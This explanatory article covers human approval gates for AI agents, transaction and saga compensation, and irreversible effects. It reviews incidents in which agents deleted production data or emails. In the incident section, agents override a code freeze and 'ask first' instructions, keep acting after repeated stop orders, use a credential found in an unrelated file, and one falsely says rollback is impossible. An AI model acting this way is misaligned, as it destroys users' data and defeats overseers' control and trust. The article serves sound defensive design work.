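# Human approval and irreversible effects in AI agents: what order they happen in and what an approval gate can guarantee

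## What is an approval gate supposed to guarantee?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on the model's requests. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "refund $400 to this customer", which the software carries out by contacting a payment service, a mail server or a database. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit describes a loop in which the model reads the task and requests one or more tool calls, the software runs them and returns the results, and this repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. A quick question takes two or three passes through the loop, while a larger job can chain dozens of calls with no human input between them.

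Many of those calls only read something. Others have a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a sent email, a payment, or a deleted file. An approval gate is a step at which the agent's run must wait for a person to approve or reject a given action before it happens. The loop makes such a gate possible because the model can only output a call, which the software can hold until the person decides.

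Suppose a customer asks a company to close her account. The company's AI support agent reads her record, finds that she is owed $400, and still has to refund the money, email her a confirmation and delete her data. The company lets the agent do most of its work alone, but a supervisor has to approve the refund.

Gates of this kind are now common. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that can write to other systems require human approval by default, though the agent's builder can change the setting. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a consumer example: ChatGPT's Wallet feature, newly open to Plus subscribers in the United States, completes purchases with the user's approval. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard way of connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It does not require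 any particular form of interaction, so developers largely decide how approval works. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* note that an unattended job has no one to ask, and that approval exists only where somebody builds it.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes three common ways to keep a person involved: approval before execution, review afterwards, and triggers that halt a free-running agent when a risk signal appears. A trigger that fires before an action works as a gate for that action. Review afterwards does not, because a supervisor who reads about a refund the next morning may learn from it but can no longer withhold it.

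### What happens while the run waits

Pausing an agent for approval is mostly a matter of saving its state and resuming later. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that can cancel orders. When the model requests a cancellation, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending request and a saved state of the run to the application. The application marks the request approved or rejected, and the same run resumes from the saved state. After a refusal in Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

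An agent may wait a long time for a person to respond. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves the state and waits indefinitely. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists typical waits ranging from minutes, for a question that comes up in the middle of a tool request, to "months or years", for an approval inside a long-running workflow.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets the agent continue other tasks while an approval is pending, so that one risky operation does not freeze the whole session. "Pause" can therefore mean either that the whole run stops or that one call waits in a queue while the rest of the run continues.

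### Five instants

Five moments in the refund process matter. The clock times below are invented, and the last column shows what it would mean if the money moved just after each moment.

| Time | Instant | What happens | If the refund takes effect just after this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Proposed | The model requests a $400 refund | The supervisor receives a question about something already done |
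| 10:00:01 | Shown | The request appears on the supervisor's screen | The answer comes too late, and a "no" changes nothing |
| 10:20:00 | Decided | The supervisor clicks "approve" | Some other path has moved the money, since the gate has not yet released the call |
| 10:20:01 | Dispatched | The software sends the request to the payment service | This is the intended order |
| 10:20:02 | Committed | The payment service makes the refund | This is a second refund, and the customer now has $800 |

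Nothing in the agent loop forces the effect into the intended row. Somebody has to build the software so that it lands there.

An agent can dispatch an action before its effect is committed. The commit point is the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it where the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as when an email is handed off for delivery or a request captures a payment. Everything before that point is harmless. The agent can draft the email, work out the amount and even submit the refund to a gate without executing anything.

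Once a request has been sent to an outside service, though, the sender may not know whether it can still be stopped. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the guide to an agent product called Work, tells users that they can press a stop button while an action is running, but that the button is not guaranteed to stop it. It advises them to treat the action as done if it has already reached the external system.

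### The contract in four clauses

Mistral tells its users in plain terms what an approval gate guarantees: "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." Formal statements of the guarantee are rare. Khan argues that it is an implied contract, and that operators (the people who deploy an agent and rely on its controls) infer it from feature names, vendors' documentation and other practitioners' advice. An operator who writes a rule that refunds need approval means that the refund does not happen until a person approves it, and is not thinking about how the software schedules parallel work.

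The contract has four clauses, in wording adapted from Khan:

- **B1.** No gated effect lands between the pause and the decision.
- **B2.** A rejected effect never happens.
- **B3.** An approved effect happens at most once.
- **B4.** Nothing lands after the system has reported a stop.

B1 holds however long the pause lasts. A supervisor who takes a month gets the same protection as one who takes five seconds.

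B2 adds to B1 because a system could hold the refund while waiting for an answer, receive a "no", and then let a retry through. A rejected refund must stay rejected when the software submits it again. A new proposal, say for $350, is a different effect and needs its own answer.

B3 is included because software that resumes after a pause may redo work. LangGraph restarts the paused step from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. LangChain advises developers to place side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. If a developer has put the confirmation email before the approval request in the same step, the customer gets it twice. Khan's clause is broader than the short form above. It covers every effect of the run, including those no person had to approve, and counts a repeated attempt at the same refund as the same effect.

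B4 covers cancellations and timeouts, and it constrains what the system may report more than how quickly it must act. A system can satisfy B4 by waiting until the call in progress has taken effect or failed before reporting a stop. It must not display "stopped" and then let the deletion finish a minute later, because by then someone may have told the customer that her data is still there.

What B1 requires depends largely on which effects count as "gated". In the account-closing case, the refund, the email and the deletion all count, even though the supervisor answers a single question, because the company plainly means that answer to govern the whole closure. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also lists email, deletion and financial transactions among the actions that may call for additional review. Few operators would accept a reading in which the gate covers only the refund,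 since an email sent during the wait could then tell the customer that her money is on its way without violating B1.

Khan sides with the operator in the tests, which count a side effect on a parallel branch as a violation if it happens while the run is waiting for approval. Khan's proposed repair is narrower, holding back only the effects that a developer has marked as needing approval and letting database reads and other work continue. Someone therefore has to list the effects that must wait, and B1 doesn't help if that list is wrong.

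### The same request, run twice

In a correct run, the model first requests the customer's record and the software returns it. The model then proposes the refund. The gate records the call, saves the run and shows the supervisor the amount and the account. Nothing leaves the company until the supervisor approves at 10:20, twenty minutes later. The software then sends the refund to the payment service, which commits it and returns a confirmation. The model receives that confirmation as the result of its tool call, and only then proposes the email. It proposes the deletion after the mail server has accepted the email. If the supervisor had refused the refund, the customer would still have her account and her data, and she would not have received a misleading email.

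In a variant of this example, the model proposes the refund and the email in the same turn, as models sometimes do with calls that look independent. The software suspends the refund at the gate but treats the email as a separate branch with no gate. At 10:00:02 the mail server accepts a message saying that the account is closed and $400 is on its way. At 10:20 the supervisor notices that the customer already had this refund in March and clicks "reject".

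The refund never happens, so B2 holds for it. B1 has failed, because the email has been in the customer's inbox for nearly twenty minutes. A quicker supervisor could not have stopped the email, since it went out about a second after the question appeared. The email is an irreversible effect, one that no later action can fully undo. The company can only send an awkward correction or pay money it had decided not to pay.

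Nobody skipped the gate in this run. The supervisor saw and answered a genuine request, and the log shows that the refund was correctly refused. An auditor who looked only at the refund would conclude that the gate had worked. Khan reproduced this pattern in five of the six agent frameworks tested, which were all the ones that offer a gate before execution.

The email can also go out before the supervisor answers even if no calls run in parallel. Under a design like the one in *Agent-First Tool API*, the model receives a notice that the refund is pending and can move on to its next task, which may well be the email. Running calls one at a time, as Anthropic's toolkit does by default for tools that change something, doesn't solve the problem either. If the email is ahead of the refund in the queue, it is sent before anyone has seen the refund request. The email has to wait for the supervisor's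 answer, and queue order cannot guarantee that.

### Answers that never come, and wrong answers

All four clauses are safety clauses, which list things that must not happen, so a gate that never released anything would satisfy them all. A useful gate also needs liveness, which means that every request eventually gets an answer. Khan deliberately leaves liveness out of the contract because it depends on the approver and the surrounding software. If the supervisor is on holiday and the framework waits indefinitely, the gate still meets all four clauses, but the customer does not get her $400.

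The usual remedy is a time limit. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours, and stops waiting after seven days. Safety is preserved if the software treats silence at that point as a refusal. Khan shows that a timer that rejects overdue requests limits the wait without weakening any clause. If the software treats silence as consent, the gate only delays the action. Slides from UT Austin tell students never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission.

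The contract also does not guarantee that the person decides well. A supervisor who has approved ninety good refunds in a row may not read the ninety-first. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion automation bias, and no ordering of effects prevents it. Khan thinks a sound gate ensures that the decision is followed, but cannot ensure that it is correct. The four clauses do not establish that a recorded "yes" came from the supervisor either, and Khan leaves that to whoever deploys the system.

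The four clauses also don't ensure that the facts stay the same during the wait for approval. A gate could satisfy all four and still send $400 at 10:20 based on an account record that had been out of date since 10:10. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before making the change.

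## Which effects can be undone afterwards, and which cannot?

Some actions an agent takes before anyone approves them can be undone. If it changes the phone number on a customer's record, a supervisor can change it back. But if it emails the customer that her account is closed, the supervisor can only send a second email, because the first can't be taken back. A company that can tell these cases apart can let its agent make reversible changes before review and require approval before everything else.

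Database engineers needed this distinction long before there were AI agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, started from the transaction, a group of actions that must either all take effect or leave nothing behind. If they all succeed, the transaction commits. If one fails, the transaction aborts, and the system has to remove whatever the others did. Gray sorted actions by what that removal involves:

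- An **unprotected** action needs no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- A **protected** action is one that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database updates belong here.
- A **real** action is one that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

In the account-closing case, drafting the email is an unprotected action, marking the account as closed in the company's own database is a protected action, and sending the email is a real action.

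The protection comes from a log that records the old and new values for every change. The system undoes a transaction by working back through those records. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth, which he could follow back to the entrance, though doing so did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records what it is going to do. An approval gate follows the same rule but also requires a person's approval before the transaction can commit.

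### Compensation

After a transaction has committed, only a further transaction can change its effects. Gray notes that if a company has underpaid someone, it makes another payment. This is compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. Bookkeepers have long worked this way, leaving a wrong entry in the books and adding a correcting one.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, built a procedure for long jobs on this idea. A long transaction ties up database resources and makes shorter ones wait. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, in which each step commits on its own and has a compensating step. The database system guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensations amend the part that ran. If a saga has five steps, T1 to T5, and T4 fails, the history reads

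T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

where C3 is the compensation for T3. T4 needs no compensation because it aborted and left nothing behind. The compensations run in reverse because later steps often build on earlier ones. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, treats this order as a default that developers can change. Some compensations can run in parallel, and it may be better to start with the data store where an inconsistency does the most damage.

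Suppose the account closure runs as a saga, with the refund first, then the email, then the deletion. The refund and email succeed, but the deletion fails because the customer has an open dispute and the company must keep her records. The software sends a correction and then charges her $400. The table shows what each compensation achieves, including the one the deletion would have needed if it had succeeded.

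| Step | Compensation | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $400 | Charge the customer $400 | The company's balance, if the charge succeeds | Two entries on her statement |
| Confirmation email | Send a correction | Accurate information, if she reads it | The original email, and anything she did because of it |
| Deletion of her data | Restore a backup | Her records as of the last backup | A gap for anything newer, and a period without an account |

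The customer may have read the email within a minute and opened an account with a competitor, and no compensating action can undo that decision. Other people can see each step of a saga as soon as it commits, which may be long before the saga ends. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, says that a saga never truly rolls back, because audit records remain, as does anything others have already observed.

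On a strict definition, an effect is irreversible if it can't be completely undone, even if what remains is small. Most companies would still call a hotel booking with a $20 cancellation fee reversible enough. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for handling agents' side effects, calls such cases "reversible-with-cost". In its holiday-booking example, the flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the confirmation email cannot be recalled.

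A compensation also has to allow for what other people have done in the meantime. Suppose the company pays the $400 as store credit to a customer who already has $1,000, and she then spends $100 of the $1,400. Restoring the old balance of $1,000 would ignore her purchase, whereas subtracting $400 leaves the correct $900. Gray noted that this works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and said that no one knew how far the method could be extended.

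Compensations can also fail. For example, the customer's card may have expired by the time the company tries to charge it. Microsoft advises developers to make each compensating step safe to repeat, to record progress so that the software can resume, and to alert a person if retries don't help. Gray's last resort was also to alert a person, with the message "Help, I can't handle this".

Mohammadi and colleagues tested compensation on simulated retail customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault on each call. Saga-style compensation finished at most 7% of the tasks with the right result and no leftover or duplicate effects. Atomix, which combines compensation with other safeguards, finished 57% this way, and restarting from saved checkpoints did about as well. Atomix helped most when a tool acted but failed before returning its answer, which leaves the software with no confirmation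 that there is anything to compensate. The researchers chose the fault rate as a stress test, so these percentages don't predict how often compensation fails in ordinary use.

The order of the steps can reduce the need for compensation. Microsoft calls a saga's point of no return the "pivot". Steps with compensations come before it, and steps that the software can repeat until they succeed come after it. The company should therefore check for open disputes first and send the email last. But when two steps are irreversible, as the email and the deletion may be, the second can fail after the first has succeeded, whichever goes first.

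### A deletion that takes 48 hours

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the surrounding system as much as on the command. The same delete command can be undone on a database with a log but not on a disk with no backup, so a company can make deletions reversible by keeping logs or backups.

Backups help only if they survive the deletion. Gray advised keeping the log on several devices that fail independently. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the tools that coding agents use. Git, which keeps old versions of code, stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. In some of the 290 public reports covered by the study, agents wiped entire drives, which would have destroyed any backups on them.

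Suppose the company replaces its delete command with soft deletion, which only marks a record as deleted. The record disappears from the website and staff searches, but its data stay in the database until a separate job destroys them 48 hours later.

On Monday at 10:20 the agent deletes the wrong account, which belongs to another customer with the same name. At 15:00 on Tuesday that customer complains that she cannot log in. A supervisor removes the mark, and the account reappears with its full history. She has gone almost 29 hours without access but has lost no data. The old command would have erased her data at 10:20 on Monday. The delay moved the commit point to 10:20 on Wednesday, and until then the deletion is a protected action.

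The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Zhong and colleagues found that, in cases where users' awareness was known, users noticed the harm at once in 83%, noticed it later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people rarely report what they haven't seen. A customer who logs in once a month is unlikely to discover a deletion within 48 hours. If the agent deletes an account at 17:00 on Friday, the data are gone at 17:00 on Sunday, before anyone is back in the office. The company could count the delay in working days and send a supervisor a daily list of pending deletions.

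The agent must also be unable to purge the data itself. If its credentials allow it to empty the trash or shorten the delay, it may finish the deletion early, for instance when someone asks it to free up storage. In YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for AI agents, the agent can change files, but only the user can make the changes final or discard the whole session.

Even with both conditions in place, the 48-hour delay is weaker than an approval gate, because the data are purged on Wednesday unless someone objects, even if nobody has looked at the list. A company whose rules require approval for deletions would need a supervisor's "yes" before the purge.

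Delayed sending lets the sender cancel an email, much as soft deletion lets someone restore a record. If the mail server holds every message for ten minutes, the sender has that long to stop it. That delay would have been too short for the supervisor who took twenty minutes to reject the refund.

### When reading is irreversible

Even when an agent only reads from an outside service, its request gives the service information, which the service may keep whatever the agent does next.

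The problem is worst with speculative calls, which some agents make to save time. The software predicts which tools the model will need and calls them before the model requests them. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for breaking a lease early. The agent searches for tenant law, which it needs for the answer, and speculatively searches for available apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. The answer uses only the first search, but other companies now hold records suggesting that the user faces eviction and needs money, although the user said neither.

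Mohammadi and colleagues call such abandoned requests ghost tool calls. They measured how often an AI model playing an outside observer could identify a hidden sensitive fact from the requests a provider received. In 30 hand-written tasks with a fixed plan, the observer succeeded 44% of the time without speculation and 97% with it. Neither cleaning up the record afterwards nor limiting speculation to read-only tools changed the 97% figure.

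Only changes made before requests were sent helped. Rewriting sensitive requests in generic terms lowered the observer's success rate to 53%, and sending them to a substitute inside the system lowered it to 42%, about the same as without speculation. When a language model chose the calls, the observer succeeded 49% of the time with unrestricted speculation, 4% with rewriting and 0% with the local substitute. These methods depend on software correctly identifying sensitive requests. The prototype's labelling rules were poor at this, and their labels agreed only weakly with those of a stronger model.

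Suppose that while the supervisor considers the refund, the agent asks an outside agency for the departing customer's forwarding address. If the supervisor says no, the agency still knows that the customer was planning to leave. Khan's fix for approval gates, which holds back marked effects and lets reads continue, is safe for reads of the company's own database. Queries to outside services need to be marked as effects so that they also wait for approval.

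Waiting instead of speculating appears to add little time. Speculation reduced the median time by 5.4% in a test with one search tool, and by 12.3% with several tools running in parallel. Agents that did not speculate completed their tasks at least as well as those that did.

Information can also flow into the agent. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent cannot unread a secret, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent can open a sensitive file. If a password leaks, its owner can compensate by changing it, which makes the leaked one useless, but there is no comparable remedy for a leaked medical diagnosis.

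### Acting first and reviewing later

*GoEX* (2024), which describes an early runtime for language-model agents, proposed that people evaluate the results of an agent's actions instead of checking each action beforehand. As a safeguard, the runtime could undo actions, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it and restoring it if the user objected. It could also confine the damage that an unwanted action could do.

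One argument for this approach is that people can judge a result more easily than a request. Zhong and colleagues describe a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports. In about 80 others, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

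YoloFS lets the agent work without asking about each change. It keeps the changes separate from the user's real files, shows the agent what each command did, and lets it return to an earlier state. The user reviews all the changes at the end. In a test with 11 tasks that had hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

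This is strong evidence for reviewing changes to files, but it does not apply to emails or payments. YoloFS can undo a change because the change has not yet reached the real files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), another system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, has the same limit. It can roll back local changes, but once it has released an external effect, it can only keep a record for auditors or try to compensate for the effect.

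Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and classified 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could require approval for all such calls and still let its agents make nearly all their calls without asking.

A small share of calls can still affect many runs. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible call. Real calls are not independent. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and a long series of file edits adds many calls to the sample. An agent that answers customers' emails probably takes irreversible actions far more often than the average.

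The classification is also uncertain. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from that call's context, and Anthropic says it has limited visibility into the systems its customers build around the model. Claude often could not have told whether a deleted record had a backup, or whether an email was real or part of a test. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many calls look irreversible.

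The share was much higher among the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. This is consistent with Anthropic's lower figure, which covers all calls, most of them harmless. But a company cannot assume it will be able to undo harmful mistakes.

Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and step in. That policy is reasonable for edits to code, but a person would step in too late to stop a payment that settles within a second. Agents are gaining more tools that can take such actions. The UK's AI Security Institute studied 177,436 agent tools and found that the share that act on their environment, rather than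 reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. It also found that the number of published tool servers that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 over the year to January 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank to reverse a mistaken transfer.

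## Where did approval stand in the documented agent incidents?

A user can tell an agent to ask before it acts, and the agent may do so for weeks, but the model can still lose the instruction or fail to follow it. An approval gate holds the call whatever the model does. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, some users had told the agent to ask first, but there is no sign that any software asked them for approval before the damage.

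Six cases drew wide coverage, and four of them are documented in enough detail to establish roughly what happened. Of the other two, one is known only from a single online post, and the other was probably not an AI incident.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from a user's descriptions. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live system. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies from the live database.

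The freeze existed only in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a real one. The agent could also reach the live data, because Replit then used one database for previews, testing and production, as heise's *Artificial intelligence* also reports. Lemkin had not realised this. A command that could wipe the test data could therefore wipe the live data, and there was no check between the agent's decision and the commit point.

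After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes. The deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up. The agent also said that it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. The claim that it ignored the instruction fits Lemkin's account, but a model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

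Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and production, and announced a planning mode for discussing changes without the agent making any. According to Replit's current documentation, once a user has published an app, work in development no longer directly changes the live data.

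Separate databases protect live data without an approval step because they remove the path to it from the agent's everyday work. The protection holds even when the model ignores its instructions. Planning mode helps less, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval.

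Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears the limit, the agent's software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said her instruction was lost in the process. She was not certain that this was the whole explanation. In replies collected in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. In either case, a gate in the software would have held the deletions until she approved them, because it does not depend on which instructions the model has in its text.

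The screenshot that Yue posted, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

This does not clearly break clause B4 of the approval contract, under which nothing may land after the system has reported a stop, because OpenClaw does not appear to have reported one. Yue needed a stronger guarantee, that an order to stop takes effect promptly. That requires the order to reach software that can halt the run without waiting for the model to stop on its own.

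OpenClaw's developers moved in that direction by adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, to the phrases that the software treats as commands to stop. The change is listed in the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), a number that matches the date of the day after Yue's post. The phrase has to be the entire message, apart from punctuation, so a longer message that contains it may still go to the model as ordinary text.

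The change makes deletions easier to interrupt but does not make them wait for approval. The agent told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing, but that rule is just another instruction for the model to follow.

Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash instead of erasing them, so Yue could probably restore most of them. If the agent had been sending emails while it ignored orders for three minutes, it would have done more lasting harm.

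### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token (a key that authorises requests to Railway), found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

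The project's rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unless the user asked for them, and nobody had asked for the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

Railway's safeguard against such mistakes covered only volumes deleted through its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion. When a program sent the same order through Railway's API, the interface for automated requests, the deletion was immediate, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the same restriction in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum.

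The standard remedy for this kind of failure is complete mediation, which means that every path to an effect passes through the gate. Suppose the company in the refund example requires its supervisor to approve refunds in the customer-service program, but lets anyone with the key use the payment provider's interface directly. An agent with the key could still pay out refunds without her approval, even though the approval screen works correctly.

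#### Whose token, and whose product?

Retellings of the PocketOS case contradict one another. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes the coding tool Cursor as "operated by Anthropic". The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) describes the agent as having deleted code.

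The first-hand accounts from Crane and Railway settle most of this. The tool was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent deleted a database hosted by Railway. The token belonged to PocketOS. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know that it could also delete volumes. He had not given it to the agent for this task, but it was in a file that the agent could read, so "gave access" is true only in that sense.

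Crane and Railway give different but compatible explanations for why the token was so powerful. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that they could be limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Both can be right, because a token limited to one project could presumably still delete that project's volumes. Either way, credential confinement would have stopped the agent. If only the gate holds the key that can delete production data, the agent cannot carry out a decision to delete the database.

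#### Recovery and repair

At first the loss looked permanent. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and he had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

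Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post included in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

Railway then changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours, as they already did on its website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) gives the incident as the reason. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers create tokens. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, an employee confirmed the new grace period to a worried customer. Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable statement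 from Cursor or Anthropic.

The delay would have been enough to save the volume in this case, because Crane noticed the deletion almost at once and was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A volume would still be lost if nobody noticed its deletion for two days. The delay also does not meet Crane's first demand, for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

### A live database in the wrong field, July 2026

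*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's Reddit post. In late July the developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Within about ten minutes the agent had reset all 22 tables. The losses included user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

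The command responsible, "prisma migrate diff", sounds harmless. Prisma is a tool for managing the structure of databases, and the command compares two versions of that structure. It can do this by replaying earlier changes on a disposable database, called a shadow database. According to its maker, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The agent put the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files. Two tables were lost entirely because those files had never included them.

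Unlike in the PocketOS case, the developer had knowingly given the agent access to production. There was no confirmation step, but a gate would have been less certain to help than in the other cases. A gate that matched words such as "drop" or "delete" would have let this command through, and a person who saw only the command's name might have taken it for a comparison and approved it. To decide well, the developer would have needed to see that the command was about to wipe the live database. Antipov recommends separate test databases and read-only access by default, which would have stopped the wipe without relying on anyone to spot the wrong address.

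The project was not critical. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. Backups covered only part of it, and the developer had to reconstruct the site.

Prisma's documentation had already warned users not to give the same address for the real database and the shadow one. Version 8, described in the company's response (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*), has no shadow database and no reset command. Anyone who upgrades can no longer lose a database this way, whether the mistake is an agent's or a person's.

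### Two reports that carry little weight

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* calls the deletion alleged. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so even someone who reacted in five seconds would have lost more than 2,000. The speed doesn't show whether an approval gate was in place, since the developer might have approved the command or turned approvals off.

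On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. Gil (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the claim came from unnamed sources. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), published the same day, treated the AI's role as disputed.

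The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, a backup had failed, and no AI was involved. Priestley (2026) reports the denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, but the season has to be edited again and will not air until 2027. TV4's conclusion is not independent, because it investigated its own programme. But a named executive's statement after an inquiry is stronger evidence than an anonymous claim, so the case does not belong in a count of agent incidents.

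### The cases compared

| Case | Instruction to the agent | Gate on the path | When the effect landed | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing during the freeze | None | During the freeze, with no question to the user | The data |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Suggest deletions, then wait | None that held the deletions | Before any approval, with more commands after three orders to stop | Probably most of it, since the emails went to the trash |
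| PocketOS, April 2026 | Take no destructive action unless the user asks | None on the API, though the website had a 48-hour delay | As soon as Railway handled the request | A three-month-old copy at first, then the lost data about three days later |
| Website database, July 2026 | Repair the database's structure | None | At the start of a command that looked like a comparison | Most of the content, some of it by rebuilding |
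| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Not established | Not established | Within 103 seconds, by the user's account | Not established |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | No agent involved, according to TV4 | Not applicable | Not applicable | The raw footage, but not the edit |

### Missing gates and lost races

An approval gate can fail because it is absent, or because the effect happens before the answer arrives. The four established cases all appear to be the first kind, since no one describes a pending request for approval in any of them.

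Cursor may have had a gate in the PocketOS incident. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails can stop commands that would harm production systems. If such a guardrail was active, it failed to detect a dangerous request, which is a different fault from having no gate. Crane does not mention any prompt from it.

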